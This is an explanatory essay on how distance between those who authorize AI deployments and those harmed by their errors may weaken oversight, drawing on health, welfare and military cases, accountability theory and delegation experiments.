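# Distance between who authorizes an AI deployment and who lives with its errors

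## Who authorizes, who operates and who is affected

An AI deployment is the use of an AI system in an organization's everyday work, for instance to rank hospital patients by risk, sort benefit claims or pick out vehicles in drone video. The people involved often never meet. The *authorizer* is the person or body that decides to buy the system or put it into use, such as a minister, a hospital executive or a military command. The *operator* works with the system's output, as a nurse, caseworker or targeting analyst does. The *affected person*, such as a patient, benefit recipient or civilian, bears the consequences of an error. If the organization did not build the system itself, there is also a *vendor*, the company that builds or supplies it.

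Many suspect that AI deployments fail because the people who authorize them are separated from those who live with the errors. A hospital executive who signs a contract for an AI system but never visits the ward has less chance to notice that it is failing, and perhaps less reason to care. If the suspicion is right, hospitals, welfare agencies and militaries should change who decides and who hears about errors. Those changes would not fix failures caused by a shortage of money or technical skill.

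### From purchase to error

In a hypothetical case, the executives of a hospital group buy software that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The vendor maintains the software. When a patient's score passes a threshold, a nurse receives an alert, and most of these alerts are false. One night the score stays low for a patient who is getting worse. The nurse attends to the patients with alerts, and this patient reaches intensive care hours late. The nurse knows about this one case, the vendor knows the score's average accuracy across its customers, and the executives know what the contract costs, but none of them knows how many deteriorating patients the score misses in this hospital.

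The nurse can *override* an alert, which means departing from the system's output, but when the system misses a patient there is no alert to override. Someone else decides whether to withdraw the score, and who that is varies. *AI Governance in Health Systems*, by Parker, Economou and Silcox, draws on a working group of six US health systems and interviews with others. In some, the person who pays for a tool decides whether to adopt or retire it; in others, a review committee or the executives decide. Some committees can only recommend. If such a committee advises against a tool that the decision-makers consider a high priority, the decision-makers can send it back for work on reducing the risk. Some health systems name a person in advance to monitor each tool, but monitoring was often concentrated in the pilot phase and just after launch, and many of the people interviewed were still working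 out how staff should report concerns. Patients have traditionally had no part in choosing the technology. All six members of the working group had already set up AI governance, so the typical hospital probably has less of it.

In a welfare agency, a minister or department head approves the automation of some step in handling claims. Procurement staff write the contract, a vendor supplies the system, a caseworker sees a recommendation, and a claimant is paid or refused. A US example is the Automated Decision Support effort at the Department of Veterans Affairs, part of an attempt to deliver benefits faster. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by Congress's Government Accountability Office, covers it and 12 other AI purchases. Officials told the auditors that they had struggled to set criteria for choosing between vendors because they had too little technical expertise.

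Claimants usually have a formal right to appeal, which patients and civilians lack. But an appeal corrects only one decision, as does a caseworker who departs from a recommendation, and neither the claimant nor the caseworker can switch the system off. In US federal agencies, more senior officials have that power. The government classifies a system as *high-impact AI* if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights, safety or access to services. An agency must stop using a high-impact system that does not meet the government's minimum risk practices. Its chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing if compliance would raise the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations.

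The military case involves more parties. Maven Smart System is Palantir software that merges sensor feeds onto one map. The combatant commands, which direct US operations around the world, use it to find and strike targets. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered in March 2026 that Maven become a formally budgeted program by the end of September. Under his memo, purchasing goes through an Army agreement, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office runs the program, and the office of the under secretary for research and engineering takes over formal authorization of the system and its cloud infrastructure. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the operator's work. Computer-vision models draw a yellow box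 around a possible target. The user selects it, compares the available strike assets by time, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result on the same system. Civilians near the target have no say in any of these steps, from authorization to strike.

An operator can decline to act on a detection, and the Pentagon's leadership can withdraw the software. The rules for decisions between those two levels are incomplete. Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. Designers must also give trained operators clear procedures for deactivating a weapon's functions. These provisions do not cover systems that are not weapons or specify who may cancel a strike that staff have planned with targeting software.

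The senior review may also have mattered less in practice than the written policy suggests. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that high-level officials can waive it in cases of urgent military need. It also cited a 2019 congressional research report, which predates the current directive, according to which no weapon was known to have gone through the review. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defense bill that would write the review into law (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). The bill would also require a method for intervening in or terminating a system's operation, and a repository of failures and near misses.

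Suppliers sometimes try to set limits too. Palantir built language models from the AI company Anthropic into Maven. CSIS reports that in 2026 Anthropic refused to accept "any lawful use" of its models or to drop terms restricting mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labeled the company a supply chain risk, which obliges other Pentagon vendors to remove its models from their defense work, and Anthropic challenged the label in court. The dispute arose while Anthropic was renegotiating its own 2025 contract with the Pentagon, so the supplier was dealing directly with the authorizer, which could respond by ordering the supplier's removal.

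In a few deployments, it is hard to find anyone who authorized the AI. The General Services Administration, which buys for the US government, received a chatbot with software it acquired for tracking building maintenance. Officials told GAO that the vendor had offered the chatbot as an extra and that there was no defined requirement for it. Similarly, according to Parker and colleagues, hospitals cannot always tell when a vendor has added AI to software they already own.

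### Four kinds of distance

"Distance" can mean at least four things in these chains.

- *Organizational distance* is the number of management levels or separate bodies between the authorizer and the place where people use the system.
- *Contractual distance* is the separation that arises when an organization buys a system from a vendor instead of building it.
- *Informational distance* is the extent to which news of errors fails to reach the authorizer, or reaches the authorizer late.
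- *Distance from consequences* is the extent to which the cost of an error falls on someone other than the authorizer.

Someone can easily score high on one of these four kinds of distance and low on another, although a remote minister who buys from a vendor, hears nothing about errors and bears none of the consequences scores high on all four. A minister six levels above the caseworkers may still read a weekly count of the decisions that appeal bodies reversed, and so be organizationally distant but well informed. The manager of a local benefits office may sit beside the caseworkers and hear every complaint, yet suffer nothing from an error, because the claimant goes without rent money while the manager meets a target for closing files. A hospital that writes its own risk score has no contractual distance, but its executives may still never learn how the score performs on the night shift.

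Contractual distance also varies among purchased systems, depending on what the buyer wrote into the contract, so a study that recorded only whether an organization bought or built its system would miss these differences. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency wanted software to help communities plan for natural disasters, but could not meet their deadlines with a new contract. They used an existing one, which limited the AI terms they could add, and told GAO that as a result they could not require the vendor to test the system after the award. The Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined requirements in order to get new capabilities quickly, and officials later found that they could not hold vendors accountable for weekly deliverables. They are now adding performance requirements before they award follow-on contracts.

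The distinctions also matter for remedies. A weekly error report might close an informational gap without changing who pays for the errors. Letting each ward choose its own software shortens organizational distance, but a single ward probably has less bargaining power with a vendor than the whole hospital group has, so contractual distance could grow.

### Oversight that an outsider could check

*Oversight* here means testing a system before use, monitoring it in use, hearing complaints, correcting errors and being able to stop it. Nearly every organization will claim to do these things, so the definition is useful only if it refers to facts an outsider could check. *Local evaluation*, one part of oversight, means testing a system on data from the organization that will use it, not only on the vendor's data.

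| Part of oversight | What an outsider could look for | What is too weak to count |
|---|---|---|
| Local evaluation | Dated results on the organization's own cases, from before launch | The vendor's accuracy figure |
| Monitoring | Repeated measurements, and a named person who must act on them | A single check after launch |
| A working appeal route | Numbers of appeals, waiting times and reversals | A right of appeal that nobody uses |
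| Time from first warning to correction | Days between the first recorded report of a fault and the repair | The date of a public apology |
| Power to stop | A named person with the authority and the technical means, and any record of its use | A general statement that humans remain in charge |

The time from first warning to correction can be a misleading measure of how quickly an agency fixes faults. An agency that invites complaints will have an early first warning on file, while one that discourages them may have none until a journalist asks about the problem, so the second agency will look faster. A careful study would therefore need to date the first warning from an outside source, such as court filings or patients' own records.

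Measures of distance can also be circular. If a researcher counts the same unreported errors as proof of both informational distance and poor monitoring, the two will go together by definition. Distance has to be measured another way, for example by checking whether any reporting line to the authorizer existed on the day of launch.

### What it would take to show that distance matters

If distance predicts poor oversight, deployments with more distance should have, for example, less local evaluation and slower correction than otherwise similar deployments with less distance. To test this, a researcher needs a set of deployments in which distance varies, including some with very little, and has to measure oversight the same way in all of them, whether or not anything went wrong. National surveys of hospitals come closer to this than inquiries into disasters do.

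Studying the effect of distance also requires separating it from money, size and skill, which is the hardest part. A poor hospital may buy a score from a vendor because it has no data scientists, and fail to test the score for the same reason. Contractual distance and weak oversight would then occur together without either causing the other. This is a realistic worry, since officials at all five agencies whose procurement problems GAO examined reported trouble getting access to technical experts. Size can also have the opposite effect. Small organizations have few management levels, but Parker and colleagues found that some health systems with governance teams of one to three people relied more on the performance figures that developers reported. A simple comparison might therefore link short organizational distance to worse testing. Researchers can compare organizations of similar size and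 budget, follow one organization while its structure changes, or randomly assign people to near and distant roles in an experiment. Experiments provide the clearest evidence about cause, but usually in a setting much simpler than a ministry.

Most public discussion draws on scandals such as Robodebt, the Australian scheme that raised unlawful debts against benefit recipients. Scandals alone cannot show whether distance makes failure more likely, however many are collected. Suppose that 800 deployments have distant authorizers, 200 have close ones, and one in twenty fails badly in each group. Distant authorizers will then account for 40 of the 50 failures, or 80 percent, even though distance made no difference to the failure rate. If the distant authorizers are ministers, and journalists report all of their failures but only half of the local ones, the share among reported failures rises to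 89 percent.

Political scientists call this problem selection on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases because they show the outcome one wants to explain. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, examined research on fast economic growth in poorer countries. Scholars kept studying Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, whose governments all kept tight control over labor, and many concluded that controlling labor helps growth. Geddes scored labor repression in a much wider set of developing countries, from 1 where unions were free to 4 where unions were illegal or wholly under state control or workers faced severe violence. She compared the scores with growth in national income per person between 1960 and 1982. Among East Asian countries alone, the scores accounted for 56 percent of the variation in growth. In the wider sample, where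 slow-growing countries repressed labor about as often as fast-growing ones, the scores accounted for 7 percent, and the slope was slightly negative.

Geddes picked the East Asian countries by region rather than growth, but the region grew unusually fast, so her choice biased the sample almost as surely as picking by growth would have. A researcher who finds AI deployments through lawsuits or press coverage has the same problem. Geddes also noted that her simple test did not disprove the labor hypothesis, since a relationship might reappear once other factors were taken into account. Distance could likewise matter a great deal even though the scandals don't prove it.

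It is not always clear which outcome determined the selection of cases. Collier and Mahoney, in *Insights and Pitfalls*, note that arguments about selection bias sometimes stall over how to define the outcome and what the right comparison is. Scandals come to light because someone suffered harm, which is different from poor oversight. Terrible mistakes can happen even under good supervision, and a badly supervised system can run for years without hurting anyone, or without anyone noticing that it has. Sometimes even the system's part in the harm is uncertain. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reported that, in late October, the Pentagon's inquiry into the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, was unpublished and AI's role was unresolved.

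Investigations of failures are still worth reading closely. Investigators often have access to memos, testimony and dates that no survey could collect, and they can trace a warning to the last person who received it. Their findings can also refute some claims. One well-documented failure under an authorizer who was close by, well informed and affected by the errors would disprove the claim that oversight fails only where authorizers are distant. But investigators seldom have matching records of a deployment with an equally distant authorizer where somebody read the warning and fixed the fault.

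## Theories of why distance should weaken oversight, and reasons it might not

Most arguments that distance should weaken oversight come from philosophy, economics and public administration, and several are older than modern AI. The mechanism varies. In some arguments, nobody in particular answers for an error. In others, the authorizer knows too little or has signed a contract that leaves quality unspecified.

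### Who answers for an error

Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described the *problem of many hands*, in which so many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many different ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. He rejected two common responses, blaming whoever is at the top of the hierarchy and blaming the organization as a whole. He preferred to judge officials individually, by asking whether each one helped cause the outcome and acted freely and knowingly.

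Many familiar excuses fail this test. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) considered the official who says somebody else would have done the same thing anyway. If that excuses one official, it excuses all the others too, and nobody is responsible. Ignorance does not excuse an executive who should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. The hospital executives in the sepsis example could not have predicted which patient the score would miss, but by Thompson's standard they are still answerable if they should have known it would miss some.

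This argument is about who deserves blame, and it does not yet imply that oversight will be worse. *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) links it to behavior by arguing that when many people contribute to a harm, each is less likely to notice their own part in it and less likely to be held to account by others, which weakens their incentive to prevent it. The people who know about a defect may also be different from the people with the power to fix it. Thompson's examples are the September 11 attacks, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the financial crisis that began in 2007, which have the same selection problem as the AI scandals. The argument also concerns the number of contributors more than their distance, so it would apply to a committee of twelve doctors and nurses on a single ward.

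Blame can instead fall on one person who had little control over what the system did. Elish (2019) described this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones*, after analyzing several high-profile accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage of them. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human operator absorbs the moral and legal responsibility, by accident or by intention, and this protects the technological system. The nurse in the sepsis example is an obvious candidate. If the hospital records the late transfer as a nursing error, the executives avoid the consequences and don't learn that the score missed a patient.

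Elish studied well-known accidents, but Choroszewicz found something similar in everyday work during two and a half years of fieldwork on AI projects in two Finnish organizations. Users of new generative AI tools had to learn by trial and error and watch constantly for mistakes, although they could see little of how developers had built the tools. A working assumption was that users would oversee the tools and carry the liability.

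An authorizer may also create distance deliberately. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, define *agency laundering* by five conditions. Someone is morally responsible for a matter, gives another person, process or machine a causal part in it, and presents that part as neutral, reliable or otherwise respectable. This obscures how much the responsible person contributed to the result, so that person never properly accounts for it. In their example, a department chair who wants to abolish a subject hands the decision to a committee, knowing that its members want the same. When colleagues complain, the chair points to the committee. A chair who expected the same vote but appointed the committee out of a real commitment to shared decisions would be delegating honestly, because that chair would only have to explain the decision to appoint it.

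Rubel and colleagues consider Facebook a clear case of laundering. In 2017, ProPublica journalists found that Facebook's advertising system offered anti-Semitic audience categories, and the company explained that algorithms had created them from what users entered in their profiles. A minister could do something similar by choosing a fraud-detection system because it will stop many payments, then presenting the stopped payments as the findings of a neutral tool.

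If authorizers who want to avoid questions both add layers and neglect testing, distance and poor oversight will occur together without distance being the cause. Removing a layer would not make those authorizers more willing to test.

### Formal authority without information

An authorizer who fully intends to answer for errors can still lack control over the decision. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish *formal authority*, which is the right to decide, from *real authority*, which is effective control over the decision. In their model, a principal (the boss) and an agent (the subordinate) face several possible projects, and at first neither knows what any of them would yield. The principal learns the payoffs with probability E and the agent with probability e, and each can raise that probability by putting in more effort. An informed principal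 picks their own favorite. An uninformed principal approves whatever an informed agent proposes, because a blind choice could turn out much worse. The principal's expected benefit is

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − the cost of the principal's effort

where B is the value to the principal of their favorite project, and α is the fraction of that value they can expect from the agent's favorite.

Suppose a hospital executive signs every software contract but is well informed about only one proposed purchase in ten, while a department head is well informed about nine in ten, independently of the executive. The executive's preference decides 10 percent of the cases, and the department head's decides 81 percent. In the other 9 percent, neither knows enough and they buy nothing.

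The executive in this model behaves sensibly, since learning about each purchase takes time and a well-informed subordinate's choice is better than a guess. A heavy workload or an urgent deadline makes uninformed approval more likely. Sharing the benefits among several principals can have the same effect, because each may leave the investigating to the others.

Subordinates also have reasons to keep quiet. In an extension of the model, the agent can share information that makes it easier for the principal to investigate. Let β be the fraction of the agent's best payoff that the agent receives when the principal's favorite project goes ahead. The agent gains from sharing only if β is greater than e. If e is 0.8, for example, the agent does better by staying silent when β is 0.3 and by sharing when β is 0.9. Informational distance can therefore be large even between two people in adjoining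 offices if their interests conflict. However, Aghion and Tirole were modeling the choice of projects, so applying their result to reports of faults in a system already in use is an extrapolation.

Automation can remove the informed subordinate. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, traced this change in two areas of Dutch government. The officials who awarded student grants once had wide freedom to judge individual cases. Most knew their students, and they sometimes telephoned to ask how a student was doing. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, and by the early 1980s the officials did little more than press a button to accept the computer's decision. After a new law in 1986, the computer decided alone, and a person assessed an application only if the student formally objected.

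Speeding fines changed in the same way after 1990, when cameras and a central collection agency took over most of the work. A prosecutor could once reduce a fine if a driver proved that a traffic sign had been missing, but the new law did not permit this. At first, the penalty notice did not include the agency's telephone number.

Bovens and Zouridis call the end point of this change a *system-level bureaucracy*. Freedom to interpret the law moves from caseworkers to system designers, who decide what vague terms mean and turn them into steps a computer can follow. The designers of the student grant system did this with the rules on travel expenses, and an administrative court rejected their interpretation. A designer who misreads a rule can get every file wrong, not just one caseworker's, without ever meeting an applicant. Politicians had approved the investments and rule changes behind the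 shift but never explicitly debated whether it was desirable.

The argument covers agencies that process thousands of similar cases under a legal framework, and Bovens and Zouridis left open whether it extends to teaching, nursing or policing. The systems they described also followed rules that someone had written, so a court could compare the program's rule with the law. A model that has learned its patterns from data may contain no such rule for a court to read. The Dutch agency also learned of the problems eventually, and about ten years after the 1986 law it reorganized, partly because so many students were complaining.

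### What a contract leaves out

Contractual distance can lower quality even if the authorizer cares about everyone affected. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) assumes a public-spirited politician choosing between a public employee and a private contractor to run a service. Whoever runs it can work on improving it or on cutting its cost, and cutting cost does some damage to quality. The contract is *incomplete*, meaning it does not specify quality in enough detail to forbid the damaging savings. The politician can see the damage but cannot prove it to a court, and neither side can easily leave once the work has begun.

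Suppose, using invented figures, that a vendor could save $100,000 by dismissing the engineers who look into odd results at individual hospitals. The reorganization takes $60,000 worth of effort, and the loss of quality costs patients $70,000. The vendor gains $40,000 and goes ahead, while society loses $30,000. A public manager would need the government's consent and would receive at most $15,000, half the amount by which the saving exceeds the harm to patients. This is less than the $60,000 of effort required, so the manager keeps the engineers.

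In the same model, contractors have a stronger incentive to make improvements. A contractor can bargain for half the value of an improvement, while a replaceable public employee gets less and so tries less hard. Contracting out always costs less in the model, but quality may be higher or lower. Hart and colleagues favored private supply for garbage collection, where cost-cutting does little harm, and for weapons, because a buyer can hold the supplier to well-specified performance requirements. They wanted to keep the armed forces public. They left health care unresolved, partly because patients often cannot tell when a hospital has skimped on their care.

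Distance could weaken oversight of a purchased AI system or leave it intact, depending on how much of what the buyer needs can go into the contract. A hospital can require a minimum detection rate on its own patients, but would find it harder to write a clause that makes the vendor take a nurse's doubts seriously.

Someone also has to enforce the clauses. Hart and colleagues discuss a privately run immigration detention center in Elizabeth, New Jersey, where a riot took place. According to the immigration service's 1995 report, the contractor told its guards not to share information with the government officials on site. The service also did not do all it could to enforce the contract. Informational distance was still wide, although the officials were in the same building as the detainees.

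### An illustration with invented numbers

A single inequality can represent much of this reasoning. Suppose that oversight costs C and would prevent expected losses of D. The authorizer bears a share s of those losses and learns of a fraction q. If the authorizer considers only its own costs, it pays for oversight only if

s × q × D > C

If D is $2 million, C is $200,000, s is 0.3 and q is 0.2, the authorizer expects oversight to save it 0.3 × 0.2 × $2 million, or $120,000. It will not spend $200,000 on oversight, although society would gain $1.8 million. Once q passes one third, the expected saving exceeds $200,000 and the authorizer will pay for oversight. At a q of 0.5, for example, the expected saving is $300,000.

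A low s represents distance from consequences, and a low q represents informational distance. Because the two multiply, a remedy for one can fail if the other stays low. If s is below 0.1, the authorizer will not pay for oversight even if it learns of every loss. The many-hands problem lowers s, and an overloaded executive has a low q. A moral crumple zone can lower both. A vague contract may raise C, because the buyer has to find out for itself what the vendor isn't obliged to report.

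The inequality leaves out professional duty. Doctors, civil servants and military officers often check things because they think it is their job. In the original example, a sense of duty worth a little over $80,000 to the authorizer would tip the decision toward checking.

The calculation also leaves out skill. If nobody in the organization can interpret the test results, the same $200,000 might prevent only a quarter of the losses. D would then be $500,000, and the authorizer would expect to save $75,000 even with q at 0.5. Better reporting would not change the decision until the organization hired someone who could use the results.

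The model also treats q as fixed, although oversight uncovers losses. An authorizer who expects to pay more once the losses come to light might prefer not to look.

### The case for distance

A distant body can sometimes afford oversight that a local one cannot. If ten benefits offices each face the original numbers, none of them pays for testing. A national agency that runs the same system in all ten could prevent $20 million of losses. Even if it learns of only 5 percent of those losses, it expects testing to save it $300,000, more than the $200,000 cost of one test. The agency therefore tests, although it is worse informed than any of the offices. This depends on one test serving every office. If the system behaves differently in each, and the agency needs ten local evaluations at a total cost of $2 million, it will not pay for them.

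A larger body can also employ specialists, whereas some of the small hospital teams that Parker and colleagues described relied more on developers' own figures. The larger body may be more independent too. Thompson argues that an organization's overseers need to be independent of it and to know a great deal about it, and that these requirements can conflict. Much of the useful knowledge comes from years of working there and from friends inside who pass on what they hear. Overseers who depend on those friends may find it hard to judge them. A ward manager who chose the sepsis score, trained the nurses to use it and defended its budget probably knows its faults better than anyone, but has strong reasons not to recommend scrapping it.

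Local staff also have other interests to protect. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the agent may favor a project because it helps the agent's career or takes less work. Bearing the consequences of errors could even make matters worse, because a manager whose job depends on the error count has a reason to discourage people from recording errors as well as to reduce them. In terms of the inequality, raising s for the local manager could lower q for everyone above.

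Contact with the people affected does not guarantee fair treatment either. In the old Dutch grants office, officials decided that a girl should receive less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone with a car could pay for their own education. Bovens and Zouridis cite research in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems (programs that apply rules to a case) fully supported them. Most errors occurred where the system gave incomplete support and civil servants relied on it too heavily.

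Aghion and Tirole found another benefit of a boss's absence. In their model, the more often a boss intervenes, the less reason an agent has to find out which project is best, so a firm does best to keep its managers somewhat overloaded. This supports distance only for some parts of oversight. Aghion and Tirole accept that closer checking makes agents behave better when both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement. Checking a sepsis score for missed patients is that kind of task. Looking for a fault that nobody has yet imagined takes initiative, and an executive who constantly interferes might discourage it.

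In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) argue that AI need not scatter responsibility. They call an arrangement that lets responsibility dissipate an *ethics sink*, and attribute such sinks to how people design the technology and the institution. They recommend clear human lines of accountability and staff who can verify that a system is working correctly, and a bureaucracy with many levels could provide both. Good oversight may therefore be possible at a distance, but an authorizer who benefits from an ethics sink has little reason to remove it. Schmitz and Bryson also see a danger in replacing many caseworkers with similar systems, because staff differ in moral outlook, which helps explain why some question instructions or blow the whistle.

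### Predictions that evidence could separate

The theories differ most clearly over what should happen when one kind of distance changes and everything else stays the same.

| Change or comparison | Prediction if distance is the main problem | Rival prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Authorizers begin to receive regular error reports | They test more and correct faults sooner | Little changes, because they bear too little of the loss or lack skilled staff |
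| Authorizers begin to pay for errors | Errors fall, including in outside records such as court files | The organization's own error count falls, but outside records show no improvement |
| Central and local authorizers have equal budgets and expertise | Local authorizers oversee better | Central authorizers do as well, or do better because they are more independent |
| Similar organizations buy or build the same kind of system | Bought systems do worse in whatever the contract leaves out | Results follow the organization's skill, whether it bought or built |
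| An organization removes a management level | Oversight improves | Nothing improves, because the authorizer never wanted scrutiny |

The results could also differ between parts of oversight. If close authorizers hear about more faults but stop fewer faulty systems, that would fit Thompson's conflict between knowledge and independence. It would then make more sense to have local staff report faults and an outside body decide whether the system stays in use than to move the whole job nearer to the ward or further from it.

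## Experiments on delegation, blame and distance from harm

Laboratory experiments can vary one kind of distance while holding money, skill and size constant. The best-known early experiments varied how physically close people were to someone they believed they were hurting.

### Closeness to the victim

In the early 1960s, the Yale psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers they were helping with a study of learning. An experimenter instructed each volunteer to give a "learner" a stronger electric shock for each wrong answer, up to 450 volts. The learner was an accomplice and received no shocks. Milgram ran four versions that differed in how close the volunteer was to the learner, each with 40 men. When the learner sat in another room and the volunteer heard only pounding on the wall, 26 of the 40 gave the maximum shock. When the volunteer could also hear the learner's complaints, 25 did.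 With the learner in the same room, the number fell to 16, and when the volunteer had to force the learner's hand onto a metal plate, it fell to 12.

These volunteers were operators carrying out someone else's instructions, so the four versions concern the operator's distance from the affected person. Two other versions are more relevant to authorizers. When the experimenter left and gave his orders by telephone, only 9 of 40 volunteers obeyed to the end. Some gave weaker shocks than he had ordered while assuring him they were following instructions. The authorizer's absence protected the learner here, but it also meant he received false reports. In the other version, the volunteer did a supporting task while someone else pressed the switch, and 37 of 40 continued to the end.

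Later work makes the percentages hard to interpret. Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2020), in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, reanalyzed an unpublished study by Milgram's assistant and found that volunteers who believed the learner was in pain were more likely to stop. Volunteers who could not see the learner may have found it easier to suspect a trick, so disbelief may explain some of the apparent effect of distance. Recordings also show that the experimenter often departed from his script. Milgram's volunteers were under direct orders, unlike a hospital executive deciding whether to keep a faulty risk score in use.

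### Delegating a selfish choice

Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, ran three experiments in which principals repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients received significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. Principals tended to choose the agents who would share the least, so they could get a selfish result without making the split themselves.

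Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, measured how much blame a person avoids this way. They put students in Zurich into groups of four with 20 points to divide, each worth about $2.40. The first player could give everyone 5 points, or give 9 each to the first and second players and 1 each to the two receivers. The first player could also leave the choice to the second player, who gained just as much from the uneven split. One of the receivers could then spend a point to take up to seven points away from the others. Receivers stated in advance how they would respond to each outcome, so the same person judged both direct and delegated decisions.

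In the main version, with 144 students, first players who themselves chose the uneven split lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment. When they delegated and the second player chose it, they lost 1.31 points, 69 percent less, and the second player lost 3.96. Delegating also gave first players the highest expected payoff, at 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the even split and 4.73 for choosing the uneven one.

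Avoiding punishment was a large part of the motive for delegating. When receivers could punish, 56 percent of first players delegated, compared with 17 percent when receivers could not. In a separate version, 96 students played ten rounds. Delegation rose from 53 percent in the first five rounds to 66 percent in the last five, and receivers did not learn to punish delegators more.

Delegation changed who took the blame, but it barely changed how often receivers got the uneven split. Where receivers could punish, 38 percent of groups ended with the uneven split when the first player had to decide alone, and 39 percent did when delegation was possible. The samples were small, at 32 and 36 groups. One likely reason for the contrast with Hamman and colleagues is that their principals could pick their agents, while Bartling and Fischbacher assigned the second player at random. An institution buying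 AI is more like a principal who can pick, since it can compare vendors and choose the product that suits it.

Bartling and Fischbacher proposed a measure of responsibility that predicted punishment better than measures based on unequal payoffs or intentions. It assigns responsibility according to how much each player's action raised the probability of the uneven split. Suppose that probability is 40 percent before anyone moves. The first player raises it to 70 percent by delegating to someone known to be selfish, and the second player then makes the split certain. Each has added 30 points, so each bears half of the responsibility. If the second player had been no more selfish than average, delegating would have added almost nothing, and the first player would have borne almost no responsibility.

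By this measure, an authorizer who buys a system with a known high error rate deserves much of the blame for its errors. But outsiders can assign blame this way only if they know the error rate and who chose the system. The receivers in Zurich saw every move and could punish anyone in the group. A person whose benefit claim fails may not know that an AI system was involved, and has no comparable way to punish a minister.

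Unlike the operator in a moral crumple zone, the second player also had a free choice and profited from it. Bartling and Fischbacher describe an experiment by Coffman (2011) that is closer to the operator's situation. A first player could keep $10 instead of sharing it with a recipient, or could take up to $10 from an intermediary, who then had that much less to pass on. An observer could punish only the first player. Taking the full $10 from the intermediary left the recipient with nothing, just as keeping it directly did, yet observers punished it less, even though the intermediary had no say.

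Delegating to a machine may shift less blame than delegating to a person. In another version of the Zurich experiment, with 132 students, the first player could delegate to a computerized die that picked the uneven split 40 percent of the time. When it did, the first player lost 2.98 points, compared with 4.64 for choosing that split directly. That 36 percent reduction was about half the reduction from delegating to a person. People might treat an AI system as something between a die and a colleague, since it appears to exercise judgment. *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022), a research summary from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, reports that input from AI diffuses its users' perceived responsibility for racial bias.

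### Instructing a machine to cheat

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) examined whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them, and whether the way they instruct the machine matters. In their first study, 597 people in the United States saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point they reported. Honest reporting earned 35 cents, and reporting ten sixes earned 60.

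Köbis and colleagues randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group reported the die rolls themselves, and the other three instructed a simple program to do it. One of these three groups wrote a rule for each face of the die, such as "if the roll is 2, report 6". Another chose one of three datasets to train the program, in which the reports were always accurate, sometimes inflated or always six. The third set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

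| Way of reporting | What a participant did in order to cheat | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting in person | Entered a false number | 95% |
| Writing rules | Specified the false number in advance | About 75% |
| Choosing training data | Picked a dataset with false reports | About 50% |
| Setting a goal | Moved the dial away from accuracy | About 15% |

In a second study, 801 people did the same task, but those offered a machine could choose whether to use it. About half used it, regardless of how they had to instruct it, and their honesty rates were close to those in the table.

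Köbis and colleagues explain the cheating by suggesting that a vague instruction lets people profit from a lie without having to spell it out. This explanation is incomplete, because people who wrote explicit rules also cheated more than people who reported in person, which the researchers had not expected. Writing a false rule once may feel different from entering a false number ten times.

The 15 percent figure also needs careful interpretation because only one of the seven dial positions counted as honest. Participants turning the dial at random would have landed on that position about 14 percent of the time, and someone unsure what the dial did might have left it near the middle and been counted as a partial cheat. But the main findings held when the researchers used the size of the reported rolls instead of these categories, and when they relabeled the ends of the dial to refer only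 to how much the program should prioritize profit. Confusion is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference.

A welfare agency that asks a vendor to maximize recovered overpayments resembles the participants who set the dial. If procurement rules made the agency state how the system should treat a claimant with irregular earnings, it would be more like the participants who wrote rules. That seems a reasonable argument for detailed specifications, although the experiment had no contracts, lawyers or auditors, and nobody had to approve the instruction. Participants could gain at most 25 cents by lying, and they gave their instruction once instead of revising it over months as results came in. Larger stakes could make an official more tempted to cheat or more careful, and we can't tell which from this experiment.

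These participants also differed from authorizers who neglect oversight, because they knew when a report was false. Those authorizers often don't know what their system is getting wrong, and they fail by not making the effort to find out. An experiment on willingness to cheat is only indirect evidence about that failure.

Köbis and colleagues then had people write instructions in ordinary language to compare human and machine agents directly. In the die task, 390 principals each wrote one instruction for a person and one for a language model. They did not ask the machine for detectably more cheating. In a second task, 695 principals earned money and had to declare it for a 35 percent tax that went to the Red Cross. They intended machine agents to declare 82.9 percent of the income and human agents to declare 85.0 percent, a small but statistically significant difference.

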